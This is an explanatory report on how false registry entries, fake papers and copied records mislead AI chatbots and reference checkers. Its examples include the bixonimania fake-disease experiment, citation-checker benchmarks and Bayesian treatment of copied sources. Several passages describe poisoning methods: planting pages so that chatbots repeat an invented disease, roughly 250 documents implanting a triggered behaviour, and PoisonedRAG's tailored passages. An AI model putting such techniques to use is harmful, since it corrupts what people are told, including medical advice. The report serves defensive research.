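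The server is a more plausible source for Perplexity's answer about how common the condition was. Perplexity gave that answer on April 27, according to Heilig's post *BIXONIMANIA & CO* on the Medical University of Vienna's library blog. The paper with the figure of 1 in 90,000 had gone online the previous morning. But the first blog post was titled "How many people suffer from Bixonimania?", so Perplexity may have found its answer there.

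Osmanovic Thunström had planned the demonstration around training data, particularly Common Crawl, but the first answers probably came too soon to be based on it. Developers normally finish collecting training text months before they release a model, and Copilot answered about four weeks after the first post. Copilot and Perplexity can both search the web while answering, so they most likely found the planted pages that way. Models released later may also have learned the word in training.

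The wording of each question also matters. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes conversations that began with symptoms. When she mentioned pink eyelids, a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis or allergies. When she ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen, it would suggest other conditions, such as hyperpigmentation (darkened skin), and "eventually end up in bixonimania". A patient who stopped at the first answer would not have heard of it.

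The experiment had no control condition, such as a second invented disease that the team kept offline. The lack of a control matters less for the conversations about symptoms. The team had only just coined the word "bixonimania", so a chatbot that offered it to someone who hadn't used it must have got it from the planted text or from something that repeated it.

Answers to "What is bixonimania?" are weaker evidence because the question already contains the name. Copilot could have called the condition rare and intriguing without finding anything about it. Gemini's answer mentioned blue light, a detail from the planted story that it could hardly have guessed from the name. But some of the questions also mentioned blue light, so this detail is conclusive only if Gemini's question didn't mention it.

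The published accounts show that content from a few planted pages could reach several widely used chatbots, but they quote individual answers without reporting how many questions the team asked or how often the name came up. A stronger test would invent 50 conditions, publish papers about a random 25, and have people who did not know which 25 had been published ask about all 50 sets of symptoms. But publishing 25 fake diseases would be hard to justify ethically, and Osmanovic Thunström's team consulted doctors and patients before publishing even one.

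The experiment is also a poor test of well-guarded registries. The preprint server labelled both papers as not peer-reviewed, and its publisher disclaimed responsibility for their contents. The server approved the first paper ten days after receiving it, so it had some kind of admission check, but the check evidently did not require the authors, their university or their patients to be real. Osmanovic Thunström calls preprints "academia's sort of tabloids" and had expected AI systems to give them less weight.

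### From a preprint to a medical journal

The false claim then entered a more trusted part of the medical literature. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in northern India. In a passage about screens, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of this darkening, cited a source, and said that research on the mechanism was under way.

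The study's measurements did not depend on that sentence. Patients with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours of screen time a day, compared with 3.1 hours for patients with mild darkening, though only 11 patients had severe darkening. The invented condition fitted this result, which probably made the condition easier to believe. The claim had come from a server that did not endorse its papers, but it now appeared in Cureus, which says it is peer-reviewed, and PubMed Central carried the study.

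Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the Cureus study made chatbots more likely to treat the condition as real. This would be circular confirmation, similar to the case of the chatbot that accepted a ghost reference because an article cited it. Her claim is plausible, but she gives no figures for before and after November 2024. Showing the effect would require asking the same chatbots the same questions many times in both periods, while allowing for changes to the chatbots.

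The planted papers also contained false references. The second paper's bibliography lists two articles from 2023 with "bixonimania" in their titles, although the team did not introduce the condition to the public until 2024. Software that creates an index entry from a reference alone could turn each of these into another synthetic record. A reader searching for the condition would then seem to find a small literature by several unrelated groups.

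Cureus retracted the study 16 months after publishing it. The preprint server left the second paper up for 23 months. The withdrawal notice for Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* describes its content as "fabricated and non-authentic", and the paper itself had said much the same from the start. The server has also removed the first paper, and the page for the second now shows the notice instead of the text, which should help any system that reads the current page.

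Several chatbots began to answer correctly after Nature's report. This is easier now than in 2024, because a search for bixonimania finds a Wikipedia article and many news stories that call it a hoax. Bixonimania is therefore no longer much use as a test, since a chatbot that answers correctly may only have found one of these pages and might not recognise an invented disease that no journalist had exposed.

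The documented damage from the experiment is a set of wrong answers and one retracted study, and no account of the experiment describes harm to a patient.

### False statements in training data

In a 2025 study in Nature Medicine, Alber and colleagues tested how false training text affects models. They trained some models on the original text and others on the same text with a small part replaced by medical misinformation, then compared the two groups.

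NYU Langone, the medical centre that publicised the work, says that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful responses increased by 4.8% at that level. The models' scores on standard language tests did not change, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the corruption.

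In a training set of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.001% is a million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 words. The second bixonimania paper contains about 2,000 words, so it would take several hundred papers of that length to make up the amount. Leading models now train on many trillions of tokens, which would raise the number to tens of thousands of papers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about an organised campaign, or a registry with a great many false entries, than about one bad record.

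The share of the whole training set may not be the right measure, however. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of planted documents mattered more. About 250 documents were enough to change the behaviour of models of very different sizes, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. That is quite different from learning that an invented disease is real, so the same number may not apply to false facts.

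The amount of true text on the same subject probably matters as well. Accurate text in the training data can counteract misinformation about a familiar treatment, but every text that mentions an invented condition treats it as real until someone exposes it. A synthetic record could therefore be easier to learn than a false statement about something well known. However, a model may barely retain a word that appears only a few times in its training data. Alber's experiment does not show which effect is stronger.

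Alber and colleagues also tested a way to catch harmful answers after a model has written them. Their program extracted medical claims from each answer and looked for them in a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as linked pairs, such as a drug and the disease it treats. It flagged answers with claims the graph did not support. The program caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and about four in five of the passages it flagged were harmful. That share would probably be lower in everyday use, because harmful answers should be rarer there than in a test designed to include many of them.

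This method works regardless of how the model learned the false claim, which helps when nobody can find and delete the claim inside the model. But it treats another registry as ground truth. A graph that experts completed before 2024 would have no entry for bixonimania, so the program would flag it, while a graph that software updates from journal articles might have added the condition after the Cureus study. Freezing the graph would prevent this, but the program would then also flag newly discovered diseases.

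### False documents among true ones

In retrieval experiments, researchers place false documents in a collection of genuine ones, ask a model questions, and count how often it gives the planted answer. Even a tiny minority of false documents can produce that answer, because the model receives only the few passages that the search software selects.

The best-known of these experiments is *PoisonedRAG*, which Zou, Geng and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025. For each question, they added five false passages to a collection of millions of texts. The models gave the planted answer about 90% of the time, even though the questions had correct answers and the collection contained genuine text about them.

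That figure is close to a worst case. The researchers knew the questions in advance and wrote the false passages to suit them, but someone who files false company accounts does not know what a chatbot's users will ask. The researchers also chose the collection and the search software, and a commercial search engine may rank an unfamiliar page far lower than theirs did.

For invented things, though, laboratory tests are closer to ordinary use than they seem. No genuine document uses the name of a nonexistent disease or company, so when a question includes that name, the search software will select the false record unless it excludes the source altogether. That would explain how the bixonimania team succeeded with only a few pages and, as Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, without "a lot of effort".

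This also limits the value of a common defence, which is to retrieve more documents and follow the majority. Doing so can help when most documents about a subject are accurate, but not when they all repeat the same invention.

### Whether an official-looking source makes a false claim more convincing

A registry entry usually carries more authority than a social media post. If models take that into account, a false entry in a trusted registry could mislead them more than the same statement elsewhere.

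In February 2026, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a large test of this in The Lancet Digital Health. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, they gave models three kinds of text containing false medical claims: real hospital discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation added to each, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short patient cases written by doctors. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms", and several models accepted this as ordinary medical advice.

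Models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. The figure was almost 47% for hospital notes and 9% for Reddit posts, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai's press release gives nine models and more than a million prompts, Reuters gives 20 models, and a commentary posted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts.

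The source of the text may not explain all of the gap between 47% and 9%. The Reddit claims were common myths, and the models' training data probably included many articles debunking them. The hospital recommendations were newly invented and placed in otherwise accurate notes. Isolating the effect of the source would require putting the same claim in both settings.

Another part of the study came closer to this by repeating each claim with different wording. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that adding an appeal to authority, such as a senior doctor's endorsement, raised acceptance only from about 32% to 35%. Most other forms of bad argument lowered acceptance. Authority does seem to make models more likely to accept a false claim, but the effect in this cleaner comparison is much smaller than the headline figures suggest. Larger models tended to accept fewer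 false claims, with some exceptions.

Unlike the tests above, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) gave models sources that disagreed, using real web pages on contested questions. The models mostly followed the page most relevant to the question. They largely ignored features that people tend to value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. These results suggest that a false page that addresses the question directly could influence a model more than a careful page that addresses it less directly.

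*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested how 13 openly available models handled conflicting information credited to different sources. The models generally preferred information credited to a government or newspaper over information credited to individuals or social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse that preference.

The two studies suggest that models respond to labels, but not in a way that anyone should rely on. Preferring official sources is sensible when the source has checked its facts, and it would have protected a model against most Reddit myths. But it can mislead the model when a government register publishes whatever a filer sends, as the British company register did for years. The effect of repetition is a particular problem for registries because other databases copy their entries automatically, so a model could treat twenty copies of one false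 vulnerability report as separate sources.

### When the falsehood is in the question

Other experiments put the invented detail directly in the user's question. News reports often discuss these experiments alongside bixonimania, but the experiments measure how readily a model accepts a false premise. They don't involve a registry accepting a false record or a model having to find one.

Mount Sinai researchers published a well-known example in Communications Medicine in August 2025. They wrote 300 medical questions, each containing one fabricated detail, such as a blood test for "serum neurostatin" or a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Six chatbots accepted and elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. (Medical Economics (2025) gives the top rate as 83%.)

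The researchers then added a short warning that the question might contain inaccurate information. With the warning, the average rate at which the six chatbots treated the invented information as real fell from 66% to 44%. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* presents the warning as a practical safeguard. It is easy to add, but it did not prevent most of the errors.

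These figures serve roughly as the control that the bixonimania experiment lacked. Nobody had planted papers about serum neurostatin, yet chatbots discussed it confidently more often than not. The planted papers may therefore have played no part when a chatbot in 2024 answered a question about bixonimania as though the condition were real. An answer that supplies the name or a distinctive detail without the user's help is better evidence that the chatbot drew on the planted papers.

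The remedies differ too. A model that accepts false premises needs to flag unfamiliar terms more often, and letting it look them up in a reliable registry should help. If the registry contains a synthetic record for a term, the same lookup would make the model more likely to accept the falsehood, because the record would appear to confirm it. An experiment could test this by giving a model the same invented term with no registry, with an accurate registry and with a contaminated one.

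A high error rate also doesn't show how dangerous the errors are. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics. Of these, 45 named something that did not exist, so any substantive explanation of it was wrong. The researchers also checked the models' citations against PubMed and Crossref. They classified errors by their likely consequences, because a clinician may waste time looking for an invented citation but may use an invented treatment protocol on a patient. The classification is a judgement about what a clinician would do, since the study tested the models' answers and not treatment decisions.

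## Tests of tools that check references against databases

A few researchers can look up a few hundred references by hand, as Allaf and Ozcan did in PubMed and Crossref, but a conference with 20,000 submissions needs software. In tests, the best programs catch nearly all invented references, though most also flag many real ones. Hardly any test includes fake references that already have an entry in the database.

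### From a bibliography to a verdict

A reference checker extracts the bibliography from a document and splits each reference into title, authors, year and other details. It then searches one or more databases, compares the reference with the closest record, and decides whether to flag the reference.

*CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a typical free tool. It searches Crossref for the three closest records and calculates each title's similarity as 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other and *n* is the length of the longer title. Two 50-character titles that differ by five characters are therefore 90% similar. If the title matches well but the authors don't, the tool subtracts half of the amount by which the author match falls short of 100%. A reference with a perfect title and half the right authors scores 75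 out of 100, before further deductions for suspected inventions. If the match scores below 70 or something looks wrong, the tool also searches Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It reports that the work exists if the match scores above 50.

Each step can go wrong, starting with extraction. In January 2026 Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers could not be traced, but he withdrew the figure in November in a new version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*. His software had read PDF files with missing spaces, so it joined DOIs to the words after them and reported the DOIs as broken. It also seems to have mistaken pieces of tables for references. None of the 939 references it flagged was fabricated. İlter later found 13 fabrications, nine of them in papers from which the software had extracted no references.

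Parsing programs also lose references. Sakai and colleagues found that one popular program sometimes returned about 10 references from a paper with 50, because it failed when the list ran over several pages.

A search can fail because the database lacks the work or because it refuses automated queries. İlter's corrected method records a failed query as "not checked" and never as evidence that a work doesn't exist. Even so, 19 real works were missing from every index the software searched.

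Comparing references with database records is hardest when a fake reference combines parts of real ones. One paper cited Self-Refine, a real AI paper, with its correct arXiv number but invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Looking up the number would seem to confirm the reference. İlter's software classified eight of the 13 fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works.

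The final decision on a reference depends on what counts as fabricated. Denny and colleagues required both verifiably false details and repeated failed manual searches before calling a reference fabricated. Other researchers count a real paper cited with the wrong venue as fabricated, which makes strict tools look better and lenient ones worse.

### Catching fakes without flagging real papers

Badalova and Mayr, of the German social science institute GESIS, tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33.

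| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it flagged half of the real references. The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document, so the ranking could easily change with other papers. HalRef was at a disadvantage with PDFs because it is designed for the layout of one group of conferences.

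A test that contains only fake references can't reveal false alarms, so a program that flagged every reference would get a perfect score. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) uses such a test, with 100 confirmed fakes from papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and acknowledges that it measures only how many fakes the tool catches.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found that several small language models flagged more than 95% of a mixed set of real and fake references. The benchmark has 2,526 references and 14 types of error, ranging from a DOI that leads nowhere to a title with one or two words changed. The real references come mostly from DBLP, a catalogue of computer science papers, and most of the fakes are altered versions of real ones.

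| Method | Fakes caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the DOI only | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 92% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91% | 70% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 97% | 48% |

Access to Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv helped GPT-5.1 catch more fake references but didn't reduce false alarms. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned nothing, even though each of the three lacks many real papers. Without databases, GPT-5.1 did even worse on papers from 2024 and 2025, wrongly flagging 76% of the real ones because it treated unfamiliar work as fake.

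A two-stage design did much better. A program with fixed rules settled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model, which could look them up. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the design caught 99% of the fakes and wrongly flagged less than 4% of the real references. Kim and colleagues developed the first-stage program alongside the benchmark, so they treat this result as an upper bound.

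False alarm rates also change sharply with the test material. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used one test set made from clean database records and altered copies of them, and another made from references in real manuscripts. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the first set, but 1,379 of the 2,889 (48%) in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false alarm rate fell from 94% on the first set to 26% on the second.

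Shi and colleagues nevertheless argue that the clean set is realistic, partly because a commercial checker from GPTZero caught 72% of the fakes in both the clean set and the manuscripts. That comparison omits the real references, and GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% of those in the clean set and 47% in the manuscripts. A buyer who saw only the 17% figure would badly underestimate the work of reviewing the checker's flags. Shi and colleagues' own tool did much better, catching 95% of the fakes from manuscripts and wrongly flagging 5% of the real references.

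### Checking citations in legal briefs

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports a similar test on American legal writing. Its benchmark, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 short passages, mostly from appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed. The researchers inserted nonexistent cases, mismatched case names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated rulings. They then gave GPT-5 tools to search the web and CourtListener, a free archive of court decisions.

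*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, the team's blog post about the project, reports that this agent caught every nonexistent citation but only 82.8% of all errors. The full paper gives the overall figure as 84.4%. Only 41% of the agent's flags were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the newer Opus 4.8, was correct in 76% of its flags but caught only 63% of the errors.

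The perfect score on nonexistent cases probably overstates how well the agent would perform in court. Liu and colleagues made those citations by combining random numbers with the names of law reports that don't exist. Many invented cases are cited with a real volume and page, which makes them harder to disprove.

Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to catch. The agent caught 18% of them in the results reported in the blog post and 53% in those reported in the paper. Free archives often lack the official page numbers, which come from commercial publishers, so a better model would have much the same problem.

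Gaps in the archive caused false alarms too. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as fake and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the citations it didn't flag through other sources, in some cases by finding court opinions that cited the same decision. This method worked because all 132 citations were real, but it could also confirm an invented case if a judge had cited it in an opinion, as happened in the Georgia divorce.

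### What a flag is worth

ICLR, a large machine learning conference, ran a reference checker on submissions for its 2026 meeting. The organisers reported a "significant false positive rate" but gave no figure. For example, the software flagged references to real papers whose foreign-language titles authors had translated into English. At least three people reviewed each flagged submission, and authors could appeal if the conference rejected their paper over a fake reference.

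Sakai's team published figures from a manual check of the 2,950 papers on language technology that its software had flagged. The researchers checked each paper's suspect references until they found a fake or had cleared them all.

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers flagged | Papers with a confirmed fake | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 76 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 37 | 41% |
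| 4 or more | 77 | 59 | 77% |
| All | 2,950 | 295 | 10% |

Only a little of the rise comes from papers with more flags having more chances to contain a fake. If each flag independently had the 5% chance found in papers with one flag, about 20% of papers with exactly four would contain a fake, but 61% did. Fabrications evidently cluster, as they did in İlter's sample, where two of the 50 papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications. Several flags in one paper are good grounds for suspicion, but a conference that investigated only papers with four or more would have missed 236 of the 295 papers in which Sakai's team confirmed a fake.

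False alarms matter so much because fabricated references are rare. Suppose a publisher uses a tool to check a million references, of which 0.3% are fabricated, close to Zhao's estimate for recent medical papers. The tool catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real references, a lower false alarm rate than any tool above achieved on references from real manuscripts.

- It correctly flags 2,850 of the 3,000 fabricated references.
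- It wrongly flags 9,970 of the 997,000 real ones.
- It raises 12,820 flags in total, of which 22% are right.

Catching all 3,000 fakes would raise the share of flagged references that are fabricated only to 23%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 74%. At the pace of Xu's team, sixteen researchers would need about five months to review these flags by hand. A pass is quite reliable, since only about one in 6,600 accepted references is fabricated.

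### When the fake has an entry

That reliability depends on the fakes being absent from the database. Suppose a fifth of the fabricated references cite works that have entries there. The tool accepts those 600 references as genuine and catches 95% of the other 2,400, or 2,280. Its catch rate falls from 95% to 76%, and it misses 720 fakes instead of 150. The publisher would hardly notice, because the total number of flags falls only from 12,820 to 12,250.

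The true loss would probably be larger. An index is more likely to create an entry for a fake that many papers have copied, so fakes with entries should make up a larger share of fabricated references than of distinct fakes. If they made up 40% of fabricated references, the catch rate would be 57%. The tool would also accept as real the most widely copied fakes, which readers are most likely to see.

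The benchmarks provide little evidence about this problem because most of their fakes are new. Kim and colleagues also screened their machine-written fakes against bibliographic databases. This is a sensible way to avoid labelling real papers as fake, but it tends to remove fakes that already have entries. Zhao and colleagues warn that fabricated references accumulating in databases may weaken the methods researchers use to detect them.

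To reduce false alarms, Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference for absence only when several databases all lack it. This protects real papers that are missing from one database, but it also makes fake references more likely to pass, because a false entry in any one of the databases can clear them.

### Designs that limit the damage

A checker can require the work itself, such as the article on the publisher's site or the text of a court's opinion, rather than a mention of it. Sakai's team applied this rule by hand, classing a cited work as nonexistent if a search found only the paper that cited it. The rule would have prevented ChatGPT's mistake of accepting a ghost reference because a journal article cited it. But it is slow to apply and can reject real works that exist only in print or behind a paywall. It also accepts fake papers that somebody has written and posted, such as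 the two on bixonimania.

Excluding inferred entries, which are created from references alone, takes less work. A developer can search OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, which don't appear to create such entries, and someone using Google Scholar can filter them out. Some genuine works will then look nonexistent, so a person should check the flagged references before anyone accuses the author. The remaining entries can also contain errors. Sakai's team found that both Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar had dropped a real OpenAI paper's first author. A checker that trusted either entry could flag a correct reference and accept an incomplete one.

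The developer must also consider stored results. Shi's tool stores references it has verified and immediately accepts new ones that are similar enough. If a false database entry once led the tool to accept a fake reference, deleting the entry would not make the tool check that reference again.

In identifier-only citation, a model writes only the identifiers of passages it has retrieved, which prevents it from inventing references. Tay points to a 2023 thesis that found no fabricated references even in early academic search assistants, including Elicit and Scopus AI.

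Tay considers this approach hard to apply to the open web because it needs a fixed, curated collection. It works best when that collection excludes inferred entries. It also doesn't help with existing bibliographies, so a publisher would still need a checker for submissions.

None of these designs catches a real source that does not support the claim it is cited for, because the source exists, its entry is accurate and its identifier is valid. In the flagged Wikipedia articles that Wiki Education checked, this problem was far more common than nonexistent sources. Detecting it requires reading the source and comparing it with the claim. Liu's GPT-5 agent did this for court decisions and caught 83% of the misstated rulings, but its output did not label the type of error, so nobody knows how many of its flags for misstated rulings were right.

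## How much a registry entry should raise confidence

A matching registry entry gives a reference checker some evidence that the work exists. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on how easily a false entry could have got into the registry.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. Someone who is 80% confident that a firm is genuine puts the odds at 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Dividing the first number by the sum of both turns odds back into a percentage, so 4 to 1 becomes 4/5, or 80%.

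The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then needs only one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, illustrates this with a medical test. One patient in five is sick, so the odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. A positive result therefore raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%, so a patient who tests positive is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

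### The same entry in a lax and a strict register

Suppose a customer is 80% confident that a firm is genuine and then finds it in a register that lists every genuine firm. Out of 1,000 firms like this one, 800 are genuine and 200 are fake.

| | Lax register | Strict register |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fakes that get in | 90% | 5% |
| Genuine firms listed | 800 | 800 |
| Fake firms listed | 180 | 10 |
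| Likelihood ratio of an entry | 1.1 | 20 |
| Confidence after finding the entry | 82% | 99% |

The customer might see the same page in both registers. In the lax one, the page is almost no evidence that the firm is real, because a fake firm would probably have had a page too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states the general principle that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors.

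Honest firms also lose when a register becomes lax, since their entries no longer prove much. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* describes a similar problem with video, where fakes that viewers can't spot could make authentic recordings less informative.

The likelihood ratio also varies between statements in the same entry. A company's entry establishes that it legally exists, but the ratio for its accounts may be close to 1 if anyone can file any figures they like.

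The starting odds matter as well. Tax Policy Associates found a company on the British register with claimed assets of £100 trillion. If the chance of such a company existing was one in a million beforehand, even a likelihood ratio of 20 raises it only to about one in 50,000. David Hume gave much the same advice in *Of Miracles* (1748). He weighed how surprising a reported event would be against how surprising it would be for the report to be false, and rejected whichever was the greater miracle. By that test, the £100 trillion claim should be rejected, because false company accounts are far less surprising than a company that large.

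The hard part in practice is finding the share of fake submissions that get onto the register. An operator could measure it by having staff submit a few hundred invented firms and counting how many appear. Removal figures like those from Companies House don't measure this share.

### Counting copies as witnesses

Now suppose the customer uses a database that lists every genuine firm and a fifth of the fakes. An entry there has a likelihood ratio of 5, so finding the firm raises the odds that it is genuine from 4:1 to 20:1, a probability of about 95%.

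A program then finds the same entry in three databases and multiplies the odds by 5 three times, getting 500 to 1, or 99.8%. But if two of the databases automatically copy the other one, they would contain the entry whether or not the firm was genuine. Given the original entry, the copies have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the right answer is still 95%. The program puts the risk of error at 1 in 501 when it is 1 in 21, about 24 times higher.

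Circular confirmation can inflate confidence greatly, even when every source copies the original entry accurately. The fabricated SQLite flaws appeared in vendors' trackers, scanners and government advisories, but nearly all of those notices came from MITRE's entries. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives earlier examples of false news spreading across sources, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a supposed second bankruptcy of United Airlines.

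A copy can still raise confidence if the copier checks the records. Suppose one of the databases copies the original but telephones every firm, which removes half of the remaining fakes and no genuine firms. Its entry has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the odds that a firm is genuine from 20:1 to 40:1, a probability of nearly 98%.

### Estimating reliability from the data

Often nobody knows how reliable each source is or which ones copy from others. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, review methods that estimate the sources' reliability from the same conflicting data the methods are trying to resolve. The reasoning is circular, since a source is reliable if its answers are right, and an answer is probably right if reliable sources give it. A program therefore starts from a guess and updates the answers and the reliability estimates in turn until they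 stabilize.

A small example from 2009 shows how badly this can go. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, take five sources that list the employers of five computer scientists. Only source A is right about everyone. D and E copied from C and made some changes. (MSR is Microsoft Research.)

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
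| DeWitt | MSR | MSR | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR | MSR |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |
| **Share actually correct** | 100% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| **Estimate after one round, ignoring copying** | 41% | 21% | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| **Final estimate, allowing for copying** | 97% | 61% | 40% | 40% | 21% |

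Suppose that, in the round that ignores copying, the program starts with an accuracy of 80% for every source and ten equally likely wrong answers for each question. A source then gives the right answer with a probability of 80% and any particular wrong answer with a probability of 2%, so each source that supports an answer multiplies its odds against a rival by 40. Three sources list Halevy at Washington and two at Google, so the program calculates odds of 40 to 1 for Washington, or a probability of about 98%.

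The program then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its answers. A's answers have probabilities of 99.9% for Stonebraker, 2.4% for DeWitt, almost 100% for Bernstein, 0.1% for Carey and 2.4% for Halevy, which average 41%. C's accuracy is set to 99%. In the next round the program gives C's answers even more weight, so repeating the calculation makes the mistake worse.

Dong and her colleagues solve this by looking for shared errors. Two independent sources will often agree on the truth, because there is only one true answer, but they will seldom make the same mistake. Suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, there are 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries.

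| What two sources share | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 64% | 77% | 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.04% | 16% | 400 |

One shared mistake is far better evidence of copying than several shared correct answers. The program starts without information about which answers are mistakes, so it has to estimate correctness and copying together.

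In the example, the program initially estimates a 99% chance that C, D and E depend on one another. It counts the first as a full vote, the second as about 0.21 and the third as 0.04, so Washington gets about 1.25 votes instead of three. It also estimates an 87% chance that A and B are dependent, because they agree on three people, but their two votes for Google still add up to 1.30, just enough to win. Once the program treats those shared answers as true, the 87% estimate falls to 18%. A fuller version that also weights sources by accuracy corrects the remaining mistake, about Carey, in its fourth round.

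The method also worked on real data. Dong and colleagues ran it on an existing dataset of the authors that 877 online bookshops listed for 1,263 computer science books, and checked the results for 100 of the books against their covers. The most common answer was right for 71 books. Allowing for copying raised that to 83, and also weighting the bookshops by accuracy raised it to 87.

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied a related method to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They used 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from more than two billion pages. Each fact had three parts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The model estimated separately whether a page was wrong and whether the software had misread it, since otherwise an accurate page could get a bad score for the software's mistakes.

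The method produced scores for 119 million pages. All 15 celebrity gossip sites examined scored in the bottom half, even though 14 of them were in the top 15% by PageRank, Google's measure of a site's popularity based on links from other pages. The method could distinguish popularity from accuracy without anyone reading the sites.

The method still needed ground truth to work well. Taking its starting scores from Freebase, a database that volunteers helped to build, roughly halved the measured error. But Freebase also supplied many of the answers used to measure that error, so a false record there could have raised the scores of sites that repeated it without being counted as an error in the test. Copying was also a problem, because nobody had found a way to run the 2009 kind of copy detection on billions of sources.

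### Fakes with a good record

A group that plants false entries can exploit these methods by earning a good reputation and hiding its copying. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava simulated this with 25 ordinary sources and a growing number of falsifiers. Even 1,000 falsifiers that copied their leader exactly did not change any answers. But when the leader was right about everything else and its followers replaced about a fifth of their copied entries with random ones, four falsifiers were enough to change an answer.

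Changing five answers took more than 700 of these falsifiers, so the method offered some protection against larger campaigns. However, a different group, whose members copied only half their entries, changed 50 answers with no more than 100 falsifiers. These are small simulations, and real registries may behave differently. But a good record is easy to build when anyone can copy thousands of true entries from a public register, and a fraudster may need only one false entry to be believed.

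The same weakness affects any single accuracy figure for a whole registry. Suppose 1% of the companies in a registry are fake. Someone who picks a company at random has a 1% chance of getting a fake, but few people use a registry that way. If 1,000 people each look up a company that has approached them with an investment offer, and 300 of those companies are fake, the error rate for these users is 30%, even though the registry as a whole is 99% accurate. Avis Capital's victim, for example, lost the money after somebody presented the company's accounts as proof.

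A search system can concentrate errors in the same way without any fraudster directing the user, as probably happened with the invented disease bixonimania.

The likelihood ratio can also depend on which fakes a user is likely to meet. A strict register might admit 5% of all fakes but half of those that professional fraudsters file, because they know what the operator checks. For someone dealing with a professional, an entry has a likelihood ratio of 2, not 20. The customer who started at 80% should end up at 89%, not 99%.

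Smaller categories help, but they leave fewer cases for estimating an error rate. *Knowledge-Based Trust* could score each kind of fact on a web page separately. But 74% of pages yielded fewer than five facts, so one version of its program merged small groups to get enough data. An operator that wanted an error rate for newly registered investment firms, for example, would face the same trade-off.

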